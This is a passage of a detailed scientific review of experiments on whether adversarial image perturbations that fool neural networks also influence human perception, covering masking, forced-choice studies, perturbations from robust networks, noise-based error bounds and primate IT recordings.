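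In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) compared masks that came 17 milliseconds after an image with masks that came 600 milliseconds after it. They used EEG recordings from 31 people to identify which of 24 objects each person had seen. The two conditions began to differ at 110 milliseconds, and the difference peaked at 230. Even under the early mask, the objects could be identified from brain activity, and people answered 79% of questions about them correctly, compared with 88% under the late mask. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to recurrence but acknowledge that this assumption is "not undoubted".

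There is time for some recurrence before a mask can interfere. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, the mask's signal would reach each stage about 63 milliseconds after the image's, because both travel the same route. Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, found that information about an unmasked image appears in early visual cortex after about 53 milliseconds, so the mask's signal would arrive there at about 116 milliseconds. They cite evidence that V1 receives feedback from neighbouring areas within 80 to 110 milliseconds, and *Feedback Enhances Feedforward Figure-Ground Segmentation by Changing Firing Mode* puts the influence of the next area, V2, as early as the first spikes that an image evokes in V1.

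Feedback from higher areas may survive as well. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues showed 17 people rapid sequences of 11 images while measuring the magnetic fields produced by their brains. The sixth image was the target, and the others acted as masks before and after it. When each image lasted 34 milliseconds, activity in early visual cortex peaked at 87 milliseconds and again at 169. The second peak came at almost exactly the same time as the peak in inferior temporal cortex, and the researchers interpret it as feedback from there. Their target was on screen for about half as long as the images Elsayed and colleagues used, but their masks were pictures of objects, which may have been weaker than high-contrast noise.

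Faster sequences also delayed the point at which brain activity best distinguished faces from objects. This point came at 136 milliseconds when each image lasted half a second, at 169 for 34-millisecond images and at 197 for 17-millisecond images. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues argue that a purely feedforward system would take about the same time in each case, and that the brain needs more recurrent processing when it has less visual information. If so, shortening the display may increase the brain's reliance on the recurrent processing that the experiment was meant to remove.

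Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2008), in *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing*, doubt that masks work by blocking feedback. Neurons in V1 fire an extra burst when an image disappears, and the two researchers argue that a mask hides the image by suppressing this burst through lateral inhibition, in which active neurons reduce their neighbours' activity. In tests on 25 people, masking was strongest when the mask ended about 100 milliseconds after the image did, however long each had lasted. The timing of feedback triggered by the image's appearance would not depend on when the image disappeared. They call the inhibition feedforward, but it works through lateral connections, so *Beyond core object recognition* counts their account among those in which masks disrupt recurrent processing.

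A 63-millisecond masked display probably weakens long-range feedback but leaves much local recurrence in place. Weakening the feedback is enough to make the recurrence account worth testing, even though a person's visual processing is still not purely feedforward.

### Less time also means less evidence

Brief viewing removes eye movements as well as recurrence. The eye sees sharply only within about the central 5 degrees of view, and the images were 14 degrees wide, so about nine tenths of each image fell outside the sharp region. People with more time can look around the image. VanRullen puts the fastest eye movements towards a chosen category at about 120 milliseconds after an image appears, and by then the masks had already replaced the image.

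More viewing time could also hide the effect of a perturbation without making anyone more robust to it. Suppose people accumulate evidence from a noisy signal, and the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of viewing time. If the ratio is 1 for a clean image after 63 milliseconds, a person choosing between two categories is right 84% of the time. A perturbation that cancels a fifth of the signal lowers the ratio to 0.8 and accuracy to 79%. Nine times the viewing time triples the ratios to 3 and 2.4, which raises accuracy to 99.9% and 99.2%. The perturbation still cancels a fifth of the signal, but the gap in accuracy has shrunk from five points to less than one.

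The aeroplane condition could help here because an aeroplane provides no evidence for either "cat" or "dog". In this model, the perturbation's influence would accumulate unopposed, and the share of people choosing the attacker's category would rise from 58% to 73% with longer viewing. If recurrence corrects the error, that share should fall instead. Elsayed and colleagues showed these images only briefly, so even slow responses don't measure the effect of longer viewing.

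Other masking experiments make a stronger case for recurrence by showing that masks impair some kinds of recognition more than others. In *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014), masks impaired recognition of partly hidden objects more than whole ones. In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), a mask after 50 to 100 milliseconds reduced the benefit of seeing an object's surroundings, but did not affect accuracy when there was little context. Even this pattern can be ambiguous, because harder images may simply need more evidence. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* found that masks lowered accuracy on difficult images but not significantly on easy ones, which would be expected whether difficult images need recurrence or just more evidence.

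The recurrence account predicts that masks widen the gap between the original and flipped perturbations. Elsayed and colleagues masked every image in the main experiment, so their data cannot be used to test this prediction.

### Large perturbations and a weak comparison

The perturbations were also easy to see. Elsayed and colleagues used a change of 32 levels, four times what *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used as its example of a highly perturbed image in a survey of 330 people. They had also compressed the brightness of their photographs into the range from 40 to 215 to make room for the perturbation, so 32 levels was 18% of the remaining range.

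With time to look, people may recognise such a pattern as something laid over the photograph and discount it. That would be an effect of prior knowledge about images, possibly acting through recurrent connections. The experiment doesn't separate the role of prior knowledge from that of recurrent connections.

There is much less evidence that the effect disappears with unlimited time than that it exists. Elsayed and colleagues invite readers to look at the images and report one direct comparison. Four of six people who briefly saw a perturbed spider called it a snake, while none of 13 people did in an email survey with unlimited viewing time. A small bias could easily remain even if everyone names the image correctly. Later experiments that used more sensitive forced choices found biases that persist with unlimited viewing, and one with perturbations from adversarially trained networks found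 the same effect at 100 and 800 milliseconds.

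## Testing people with unlimited viewing time

People who can take their time benefit fully from recurrent processing and can look directly at every part of an image. If either fully protects them, adversarial images should not influence them. Researchers have tested this mainly with forced choices between labels or between images.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people online about a machine that names pictures and sometimes "gives surprising answers". They then showed people the pictures that had led to those answers, and in most of the experiments people had to guess the machine's label. The images stayed on screen until people answered. Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people for each of seven experiments and 400 for the other.

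Most of these images were not small changes to a photograph. Four experiments used 48 "fooling images", abstract patterns that an automated search had altered until AlexNet, an influential early network, classified each one with high confidence as a "bagel", a "pinwheel" or some other object. A fifth used coloured static. The other three altered recognisable things in ways that were easy to see: handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture.

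Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine on average.

| Images and answer options | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
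| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, choice of eight images | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine digits other than the original | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
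| Photographs with a noise patch, two labels | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels, someone guessing would match the machine on an average of one image in 48, so anyone who matched it at least twice counted as agreeing with it. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that blindfolded participants would score about 45% on this measure. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on even half the images. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) counted only people whose individual scores were statistically distinguishable from guessing, which lowered the 98% in the first row to 81.2%.

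Firestone, who reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues before publication, replied that he and Zhou had only wanted to refute an earlier claim that such images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". He compared their measure to counting how many people lose weight on a diet. If 95% lose some, the diet is not totally ineffective, even if nobody loses much. This is a fair defence of their claim, and average agreement is above chance in every row. But the amount of agreement matters more for explaining human resistance, and it is usually modest.

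### Changing the options and the images

Agreement also varied widely from image to image. In the 48-label experiments, people agreed with the machine at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. A few others, such as a chain-link fence, plainly showed the object in the machine's label. On average, the machine's label was only the ninth or tenth most popular answer. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colours and simple shapes to rule out unlikely options, and ran five new experiments with about 200 people each.

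In the first, they chose wrong answers that shared obvious features with the image. For example, AlexNet had labeled a glowing orange curve a volcano, so the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". With options like these, people agreed with the network on 28.5% of images, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed on 49.8%. The network had picked its label with over 99% confidence from 1,000 categories, including the competing options.

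Changing the images had an equally large effect. The researchers had five fooling images to choose from for each category. Agreement was well above chance when they used the image that other people had judged most like the category, but below chance when they used the one judged least like it, even though the network was just as confident about that image.

They also made new static images with a gradient attack, and people matched these to categories no better than chance. Zhou and Firestone's static came from an evolutionary search, and they had noticed a small object near the centre of many of those images.

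Images that transfer between networks did not transfer much better to people. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks agreed on more than 90% of these images, but a network and a person agreed on only about 10% when the other labels offered were plausible. People agreed with each other more often than they agreed with the networks. Reznik and colleagues found a similar though smaller gap in their self-paced experiment. People agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, and with 17 robust networks that were not used to make the images 67.3% of the time.

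These experiments give little evidence that people and networks categorise strange patterns in the same way. They leave open whether people are sensitive to faint perturbations of ordinary photographs. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the well-known perturbed panda, even in a forced choice, and suggested that the limits of the eye might explain this.

Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor acuity cannot be the main difference between people and networks, because networks also make mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes, which people can see clearly. This is a good argument about visible changes, but poor acuity could still be why people resist faint ones.

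### Two versions of the same photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested faint perturbations directly. They first pooled Elsayed and colleagues' brief-exposure data across all three pairs of categories. In those data, perturbations of 32 levels raised people's error rate compared with the flipped controls, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points. They then had 50 people online tell cats from dogs with unlimited time. The error rate was 13.5% on the adversarial images and 8.9% on the controls.

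An effect therefore remained when people could look for as long as they liked. Both error rates are high for a task as easy as telling cats from dogs, probably in part because some people weren't paying attention, but inattention should affect both kinds of image equally. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that a perturbation this large may cover informative parts of the picture, which more time wouldn't reveal. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) also reports that images from common attacks fool people, and notes that the label used for scoring then no longer matches what people see.

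For the main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues reduced the ℓ∞ budget to between 2 and 16 levels. They showed each person two versions of one photograph side by side, asked a question such as which looked more cat-like, and left the images on screen until the person chose. Both versions had the same content, so only the perturbations could systematically favour one of them.

The team computed the perturbations on six networks together. They also made them work when the image was rotated, shrunk or shifted, because people would view the images on different screens and from different distances. Each person made 96 choices, plus eight with an obvious answer to check that they were paying attention.

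In Experiment 2, people chose which of two versions of a cat photograph looked more like a cat. The perturbation in one version raised the networks' confidence that it was a cat, and the perturbation in the other lowered it. But people might choose the first version only because it looks sharper, since sharpening a picture of a cat could make it more cat-like without adding anything specific to cats.

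Experiment 3 used photographs of things other than cats, such as an omelette. Veerabadran and colleagues made two versions of each photograph, adding a perturbation towards "cat" to one and the same perturbation, mirrored left to right, to the other. The two perturbations had the same size and statistics, but the original distorted the photograph more visibly than its mirror image did, so people facing an odd question might pick the more distorted version. A separate test confirmed the difference in visible distortion but found that it did not explain people's choices.

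In Experiment 4, the team perturbed one version of a picture towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They asked people to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others. Someone who always preferred the sharper or more distorted version would choose the same one for both questions and be right half the time. People instead tended to change their choice when the question changed.

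The remaining problem with Experiment 4 is that asking which omelette looks more like a cat makes little sense, and people may interpret the question in different ways. Those differences should mostly add noise, and Experiment 2 found a bias with a question that did make sense.

| Experiment | People | Chose the predicted image, all budgets (95% interval) | Partial η² | Cohen's d at 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
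| 2: more or less like its own category | 389 | 53–55% | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 3: towards another category, or mirrored | 396 | 55–57% | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 4: towards one of two other categories | 389 | 55–57% | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Cohen's d is the average bias divided by the spread between people. Partial η² is the share of variation that the average bias accounts for once differences between categories are set aside. Partial η² values of 0.25 or more are conventionally considered large, but here they reflect a small bias measured precisely. The bias grew with the perturbation budget and was above chance for every category tested.

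The bias did not depend on a few unusual images, and Veerabadran and colleagues found no evidence that more noticeable perturbations biased people more. The images that biased people most also tended to bias a network that had not been used to make them, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.29.

Experiment 4 does not rule out that people made the kind of educated guess Dujmović and colleagues described, such as choosing "truck" because of a few straight edges or "cat" because of a hint of fur. If so, they would still be responding to something in the perturbation that is related to the category.

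### How small the effect is

In Experiment 4, with a budget of 2 levels, people chose the predicted image on 52% of trials, while a network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. If each person's 96 trials were divided equally among the four budgets, the 389 people made about 9,300 choices at this budget, and only about 190 more of those choices matched the prediction than would be expected from guessing. Inattention cannot account for much of the gap between people and the network, because even if people had guessed on half the trials, they would have chosen the predicted image on only 54% of the rest.

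The people making these choices were not aware of seeing a cat, and Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that they typically felt their choices were arbitrary. People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images, even with perturbations of 16 levels.

The paired design can detect an influence far too weak to change what people see. Suppose an omelette scores 100 for "omelette" and 0 for "cat" in someone's visual system, and the perturbation raises "cat" to 1. The person will still say "omelette" every time they are asked what the picture shows. But if they are asked which of two omelettes is more cat-like, they compare a "cat" score of 1 with a score of 0, and over enough trials they will choose the perturbed omelette more often, despite the noise.

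A standard network given the same perturbation may switch its answer to "cat". The experiments show that people and networks are both sensitive to something in the perturbation, but not that people make the network's mistake.

Zhou and Firestone also note that people have separate concepts for looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without appearing to be one. An ordinary classifier has to pick the best label available, so it has no way to indicate that an image merely resembles something. This may explain some of the odd labels networks give to abstract patterns, but not why a photograph that is plainly an omelette gets a higher score for "cat" than for anything else.

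### Edges and image statistics

Veerabadran and colleagues then asked which properties of a network make its perturbations affect people. They compared two types of network trained on the same photographs, with nearly equal accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%). A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, somewhat as early visual cortex does. A self-attention network divides the image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others, an operation with no obvious counterpart in the visual system.

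In a version of Experiment 4, people chose the predicted image 51.5% of the time with perturbations from the convolutional networks and 52.5% with those from the self-attention networks. Both rates were above chance, but the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.062).

In Experiment 5, 396 people compared the two types directly. Both versions of the photograph had perturbations of 16 levels towards the same category. People judged the self-attention version more like that category on 60% to 63% of trials. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, often along the contours of objects in the photograph. People tended to choose the version whose perturbation had more edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

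This preference is much larger than the difference the team found when testing the two types separately. One possible reason is that Experiment 5 lacked Experiment 4's main safeguard. Both perturbations aimed at the same category, so a person who preferred the image with more visible structure would produce the same result. Veerabadran and colleagues found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets of images, but that does not rule out a general preference for edges.

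They conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle higher-order statistics of natural images. These regularities go beyond brightness, contrast and the similarity of neighbouring pixels, and include the way edges line up along an object's outline. They argue that because two very different types of network predicted people's choices, the shared sensitivity probably comes from the images rather than from a brain-like design. This is plausible, but the experiments did not identify which statistics people respond to. Edges are the best candidate so far, but they explain little of the variation in people's choices.

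### Consequences for the four explanations

The results count against the strongest version of the recurrence account, in which people with enough time completely correct the effect of a perturbation. In a weaker version, recurrence only reduces the effect. A bias of two points with unlimited time is compatible with that, but it is equally possible that the first pass never produced a larger bias. Veerabadran and colleagues list the lack of recurrent connections in most networks as one possible cause of the gap, along with several differences in training.

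The eye does not filter out all of the perturbation, even at 2 levels. People could look directly at every part of the image, so blurred peripheral vision is a poor explanation for why the perturbation had so little effect. Veerabadran and colleagues also added a simulated retina to the networks when computing the perturbations, and could not detect a reliably strong increase in the bias. If retinal blur were removing most of what matters, perturbations designed to survive it should have worked noticeably better. Low sensitivity to faint contrast remains a possible reason, especially at the smallest budgets.

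The finding fills one gap in the priors account, since people evidently perceive some of the patterns that networks use. But these experiments don't test whether prior assumptions are why those patterns influence people so little. The same small bias could come from a weak signal that people give full weight or a strong one that they mostly discount.

As the sceptical account holds, people are not immune even without time pressure. But they clearly resist these particular perturbations, which moved them two points from chance and an unfamiliar network 35 points. The 52% comes from a transfer attack, so an attack aimed at people could have a larger effect.

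## Perturbations designed with adversarially trained networks

The faint perturbations that shifted people's answers two points from chance came from standard networks. An attack computed on a network that responds to images more as people do might have a larger effect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tried this with adversarially trained networks in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, partly because earlier recordings had shown that activity in these networks more closely matches activity in the primate visual pathway. At large budgets, their perturbations changed most of people's answers.

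### Naming animals in perturbed photographs

The experiment used nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The researchers recruited 119 people online. In each trial, an image about 6 degrees wide appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen with no mask. Nine labelled buttons then appeared in random positions, and participants had unlimited time to press one.

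The team used four versions of ResNet-50 to guide the attack. One was a standard network, and the other three were adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, the team computed one untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one towards each of the other animals. They repeated this at many budgets, concentrating on those up to 30, or about 20 brightness levels per value. They chose that limit because random noise of the same size hardly affects people. The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives error rates of 13.4% with such noise and 11.6% without it.

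Perturbations from the standard network barely changed people's answers. With the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers at the maximum perturbation size no longer named the original animal. When the perturbation targeted a specific animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time. On clean photographs, 11.6% of answers were wrong, split among eight animals, so each wrong animal accounted for only a percent or two of answers. This is a fairer comparison than the 11% expected from pressing buttons at random.

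Much smaller budgets had much less effect. With the same network, people chose the target more than 10% of the time only once the budget reached 9, about 6 levels per value. With the network trained at 10, the budget had to reach 11. Perturbations designed with the network trained at 1, or with networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, worked far less well on people, so adversarially training a network does not guarantee that its perturbations will affect them.

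The effect did not depend on starting with photographs the networks were trained on. At the ceiling, people chose the target 51% of the time when the starting photographs showed the same animals but came from another source, and 55% when they were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media.

Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a network. They used a second network with the same design and training as the guide but a different random starting point, because the attack used the guide's gradients, which would have made testing the guide itself unfair. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed this second network's.

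A factor of two is a small advantage for a visual system reputed to be immune, and it may still overstate how robust people are. The second network has the same design, training photographs and training method as the guide network, while a person shares none of these. Some of the difference is probably due to the attack transferring less well to people.

The sceptical account predicted something like this. If only the standard network's perturbations had been tested, people would have seemed almost perfectly robust up to a budget of 30. Switching to perturbations from adversarially trained networks was enough to show that they were not. Networks that resemble people more closely might reveal even smaller changes that work, so Gaziv and colleagues treat their success rates as lower bounds.

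The result also fits the priors account. To change an adversarially trained network's answer, an attacker has to alter features that are hard to flip, which seem closer to the ones people use. But an attacker would also have to alter such features if the network were insensitive to faint patterns for some other reason, so filtering by the eye could explain the result too. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that people acquire their robustness through anything like adversarial training.

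### Longer viewing did not restore the original answer

If recurrent processing repairs the damage done by a perturbation, people should recover when they can look for longer. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* varied the viewing time from 17 to 800 milliseconds, using untargeted perturbations with a budget of 20, or about 13 levels per value. It reports that the effect at 200 milliseconds persisted at the longest times. At shorter times, the effect was modestly larger or no larger.

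The result at 800 milliseconds is evidence against recurrence as a general repair mechanism. That is enough time for feedback from every stage of the visual system and for an eye movement or two, yet people misnamed these images about as often as they did after 200 milliseconds.

The shortest viewing times are less informative. Without a mask, even a 17-millisecond flash leaves time for recurrent processing, so the experiment can't show what the first pass alone would do. People's near-complete resistance to the standard network's perturbations might therefore depend on recurrence at every viewing time tested.

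The recurrence account can also be defended on the grounds that recurrence can only correct an error if the image still favours the original answer. If a perturbation makes the image better evidence for "bird" than for "dog", more processing should strengthen the "bird" answer. These data therefore count against recurrence only if the people in the experiment made a mistake.

### Fooled, or shown a different picture?

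Calling these answers mistakes assumes that the perturbation did not change the true category. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this assumption can fail. They replaced a goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, and a hermit crab in another with a strawberry, using changes with ℓ2 lengths of 19 and 22, both well under 30. Random noise of the same lengths did not change what either photograph showed.

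They define a quantity for this, the smallest class-changing perturbation:

ε\*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which people would put x + Δ in a different category from x.

A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes below ε\*, but it can also be too stable if its answer stays the same beyond ε\*, where the image may show something else. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this excessive stability with handwritten digits. One of them edited 50 digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 of its range, and 40 people judged the results. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label. A network proven to be 87% accurate under any change of that size matched the judges on only 12%. The proof was correct, but the changes it allowed were large enough to turn one digit into another.

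Under this definition, the perturbations in the animal experiment fooled nobody. People's judgement determines the true category, so a perturbation that changes their judgement also changes the true category. The experiment therefore puts an upper limit on ε\* for photographs of animals.

Gaziv and colleagues reply with a control condition in which they blended each photograph with a real photograph of the target animal, stopping at the same budget. Blending had no effect on people's choices at any budget up to 30, so not every method can change what a picture shows within that budget. They call the nearby images that switch people's answers "wormholes", because these images are much closer to the original than two photographs typically are to each other, which is about 130.

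But blending is a very inefficient way to change a picture. When two photographs are 130 apart, a budget of 30 moves one less than a quarter of the way to the other, which leaves a faint image of the second over the first. Blending also uses most of the budget on differences between the backgrounds. The pineapple needed a smaller budget because all of the change went into the area where the goldfinch had been. The control condition shows that 30 is not a large budget for every kind of change, but it does not show that the network's perturbations left the photograph's content unchanged.

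Several of the team's other results suggest that the perturbations did change the content of the images. When the team started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target 70% of the time. The noise contained no animal, so the perturbation must have supplied the evidence for the target, although the images were unconvincing for some targets. Perturbations aimed at two animals at once often combined recognisable features of both. People also did not return to the original answer when they looked for longer, though they might have if the target had been a passing impression.

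The perturbation is therefore better described as adding parts of another animal to the photograph, with very little change to the image. People who then answer "bird" are responding sensibly to what is on the screen, but they may still see the dog. Because they can press only one of nine buttons, someone who sees a dog with feathers and someone who sees only a bird could both press "bird". Asking people to list everything they see, or to say which animal was originally photographed, would distinguish the two cases.

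*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) defines a perturbation as adversarial if it changes the observer's answer but not the true category, whatever the size of the change. Experts or physical measurements determine the true category, so ordinary people could be wrong. This definition works for a rotated or blurred photograph, but it is harder to apply here because no animal was photographed to produce the altered image. If the true category is the animal in the original photograph, then pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch also counts as an adversarial perturbation that fools people.

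Under Wichmann and Geirhos's stricter definition, people have adversarial examples only if a tiny change to any photograph can make them assign it to any category chosen beforehand. This excludes images that are hard to recognize, ambiguous images such as the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, and visual illusions. People misjudge all of these, but none is a clear picture that was changed slightly to make people give a chosen category.

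The animal experiment comes closer to this standard than anything before it, since it used many kinds of photographs and targets fixed in advance, but its changes were too large. The crocodile conjecture limits the ℓ2 change to 3.9 for the bananas, and the best guide needed a change of 9 to get people to choose the target one time in ten. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the conjecture. However, the conjecture no longer distinguishes people from every network, because the adversarially trained networks described earlier withstand larger changes than it allows on roughly half of their test photographs.

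The definition's treatment of ambiguity is a problem because a picture with features of both a dog and a bird is arguably ambiguous. If every image that sways people can be reclassified as ambiguous, no experiment could ever produce an adversarial example for people. A fixed numerical limit, like the one for the bananas, avoids this problem.

Borji also argues that illusions are a poor parallel to adversarial examples because illusions take skill to make, while a computer can easily perturb almost any image. That contrast has weakened because Gaziv and colleagues produced their images automatically, a hundred at a time, in under five minutes on one graphics processor.

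### People's accuracy on images from a benchmark attack

The same dispute affects the standard tests of robust networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs and 73.71% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was about three points above the previous record. To understand why progress was so slow, they examined the 2,629 of 10,000 perturbed images that the network misclassified.

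Three members of the team tried to name the object in each perturbed image. On average they were right about 64% of the time, which was 25% lower than their accuracy on the clean versions of the same photographs. The researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning roughly that people could no longer recognise the labelled object in them. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, one perturbed horse no longer looked like a horse to them.

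| | All 10,000 images | Invalid images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, on average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The figures for people are estimates that assume people would correctly name all 7,371 perturbed images that the network got right, which nobody checked. The raters were three researchers who knew what the study was about. More importantly, the attack was computed against the network, so, as Bartoldson and colleagues say, 90.46% does not measure people's accuracy under an attack designed to fool them.

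Even so, a network could get a perfect score on this benchmark only by labelling some images as horses when people would not. The scores the team projected from smaller training runs also levelled off near 90%, close to the estimated human score. Matching that human score would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors then available.

The 17-point gap between the network and people barely changes when the invalid images are left out, so mislabelled images don't explain it. More recent work doesn't suggest that networks have caught up. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more accurate a network was under attack, the narrower the set of images it confidently placed in a category. Even in the most robust networks, this set was vastly wider than the set of natural photographs. The images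 began to match what people would recognise only in the few categories where the set was narrowest.

### Why errors in noise imply errors nearby

All of these experiments depend on finding perturbations that work. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a classifier's mistakes on images with random noise to derive a mathematical limit on how far away errors can be, without having to find those errors.

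Add an independent random amount to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and let μ be the fraction of the resulting images that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose first that a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones, at a distance d from the clean image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part has a standard deviation of σ however many pixels there are. The error rate therefore fixes the distance:

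d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away from the image. The noise is much longer because it also has components in all the other directions, with a length of about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and about 39 for a 224 by 224 image. So a classifier that fails on 1% of random changes of length 39 can have an error at a distance of 0.23.

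Real boundaries are not flat, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about bell-curve noise, applies to boundaries of any shape. Among all error regions that contain a fraction μ of the noisy images, one with a flat boundary is farthest from the typical noisy image. So if μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, for any classifier.

The theorem applies only to the noisy images, so Ford and colleagues rely on measurement for clean photographs. Across several networks, attacks found errors at roughly the distance a flat boundary would imply. In two of their examples, the formula predicted distances of 0.081 and 0.246, and the attacks found errors at 0.159 and 0.189.

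In the animal experiment, the random noise had a σ of about 0.077, and people misnamed 13.4% of the noisy images. From these figures, the formula predicts that half of the noisy images would be within 0.09 of an error, or less than a tenth of one brightness level per value. Yet most answers withstood targeted perturbations a hundred times as large.

The theorem is hard to apply to people because it assumes that μ measures a fixed set of images that the observer gets wrong. A network has such a set, since it always gives the same answer to the same image, but a person may name an image correctly once and then press the wrong button the next time through inattention. If someone lapses at random on 1% of trials and is otherwise perfect, the measured μ is 1%, but there is no region of misclassified images for an attacker to reach. Random activity within the visual system can have the same effect,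 because the attacker controls only the image.

The 13.4% error rate is also an average over many people and photographs, and most of those errors would have happened without the noise. The theorem requires one observer's error rate on noisy versions of one photograph.

Gaziv and colleagues corrected for lapses. Each session included ten trials in which people only had to recognise a blue circle or triangle. The team used errors on these trials to estimate each person's lapse rate γ, then adjusted the observed rate p̂ of choosing a given category to (p̂ − γ/9)/(1 − γ), since a random press has a one-in-nine chance of landing on that category's button. The mean lapse rate was 4.9% and the median was zero. But ten easy trials can't measure a rate this low, because someone who lapses 5% of the time will get all ten right in about 64% of sessions. The correction also works on averages, so it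 can't identify the noisy images that a person would misname every time.

The distance grows very slowly as errors become rarer, as these values for σ of 0.1 show, so we can't dismiss the argument just because careful people hardly ever make real errors.

| Error rate μ | Half the noisy images lie within (ℓ2) | Levels per value at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
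| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 0.39 |

For the typical noisy image to be at least 9 away from any error, the error rate would have to be below 1 in 10^1700. No experiment could confirm such a low rate by counting mistakes, but it is plausible. For example, suppose an observer only compares the image with two stored pictures, 60 apart, and picks the closer one. Its boundary is 30 from each picture, or 300 standard deviations of this noise, so noise would essentially never cause an error. For the same reason, the argument might not apply to an observer with strong enough assumptions about what a dog or a bird looks like.

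To use the formula on a person, an experimenter would have to show the same noisy images repeatedly and count only those that the person consistently gets wrong.

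## Measuring the effect of perturbations in the brain

A person's answer shows only the end result of visual processing. If someone still calls a perturbed dog a dog, the perturbation may not have got past the eye, or it may have changed activity deep in the brain without changing the answer. Recordings from inferior temporal cortex (IT) can distinguish these cases. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that sites in a monkey's IT respond to changes that people can barely detect.

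### Attacking neurons through a model

An electrode can't supply gradients, so the team attacked a model of the neurons and improved that model every day. They recorded from 21 sites in IT, each of which picks up several neighbouring neurons. The model was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 2, to which they added one output per site, with random connection strengths at the start. Each day followed the same steps:

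1. For each site, the team took a set of photographs and computed the perturbations that the model predicted would change the site's firing the most, up or down.
2. The monkey kept its eyes on one point while the clean and perturbed photographs appeared in random order, each for 100 milliseconds followed by 100 milliseconds of grey. The team counted each site's spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after an image appeared.
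3. They retrained the whole model on these counts and chose new photographs for the next day.

They did this for six days. At a budget of 1, the perturbations changed firing 2.7 times as much on the last day as on the second. A clean photograph and its perturbed version appeared about 25 minutes apart on average, so weaker firing to a repeated image is unlikely to explain the difference.

To compare neurons with artificial units, the team needed a measure without units. If r_i(x) is the response of site i to image x, its sensitivity on that image is

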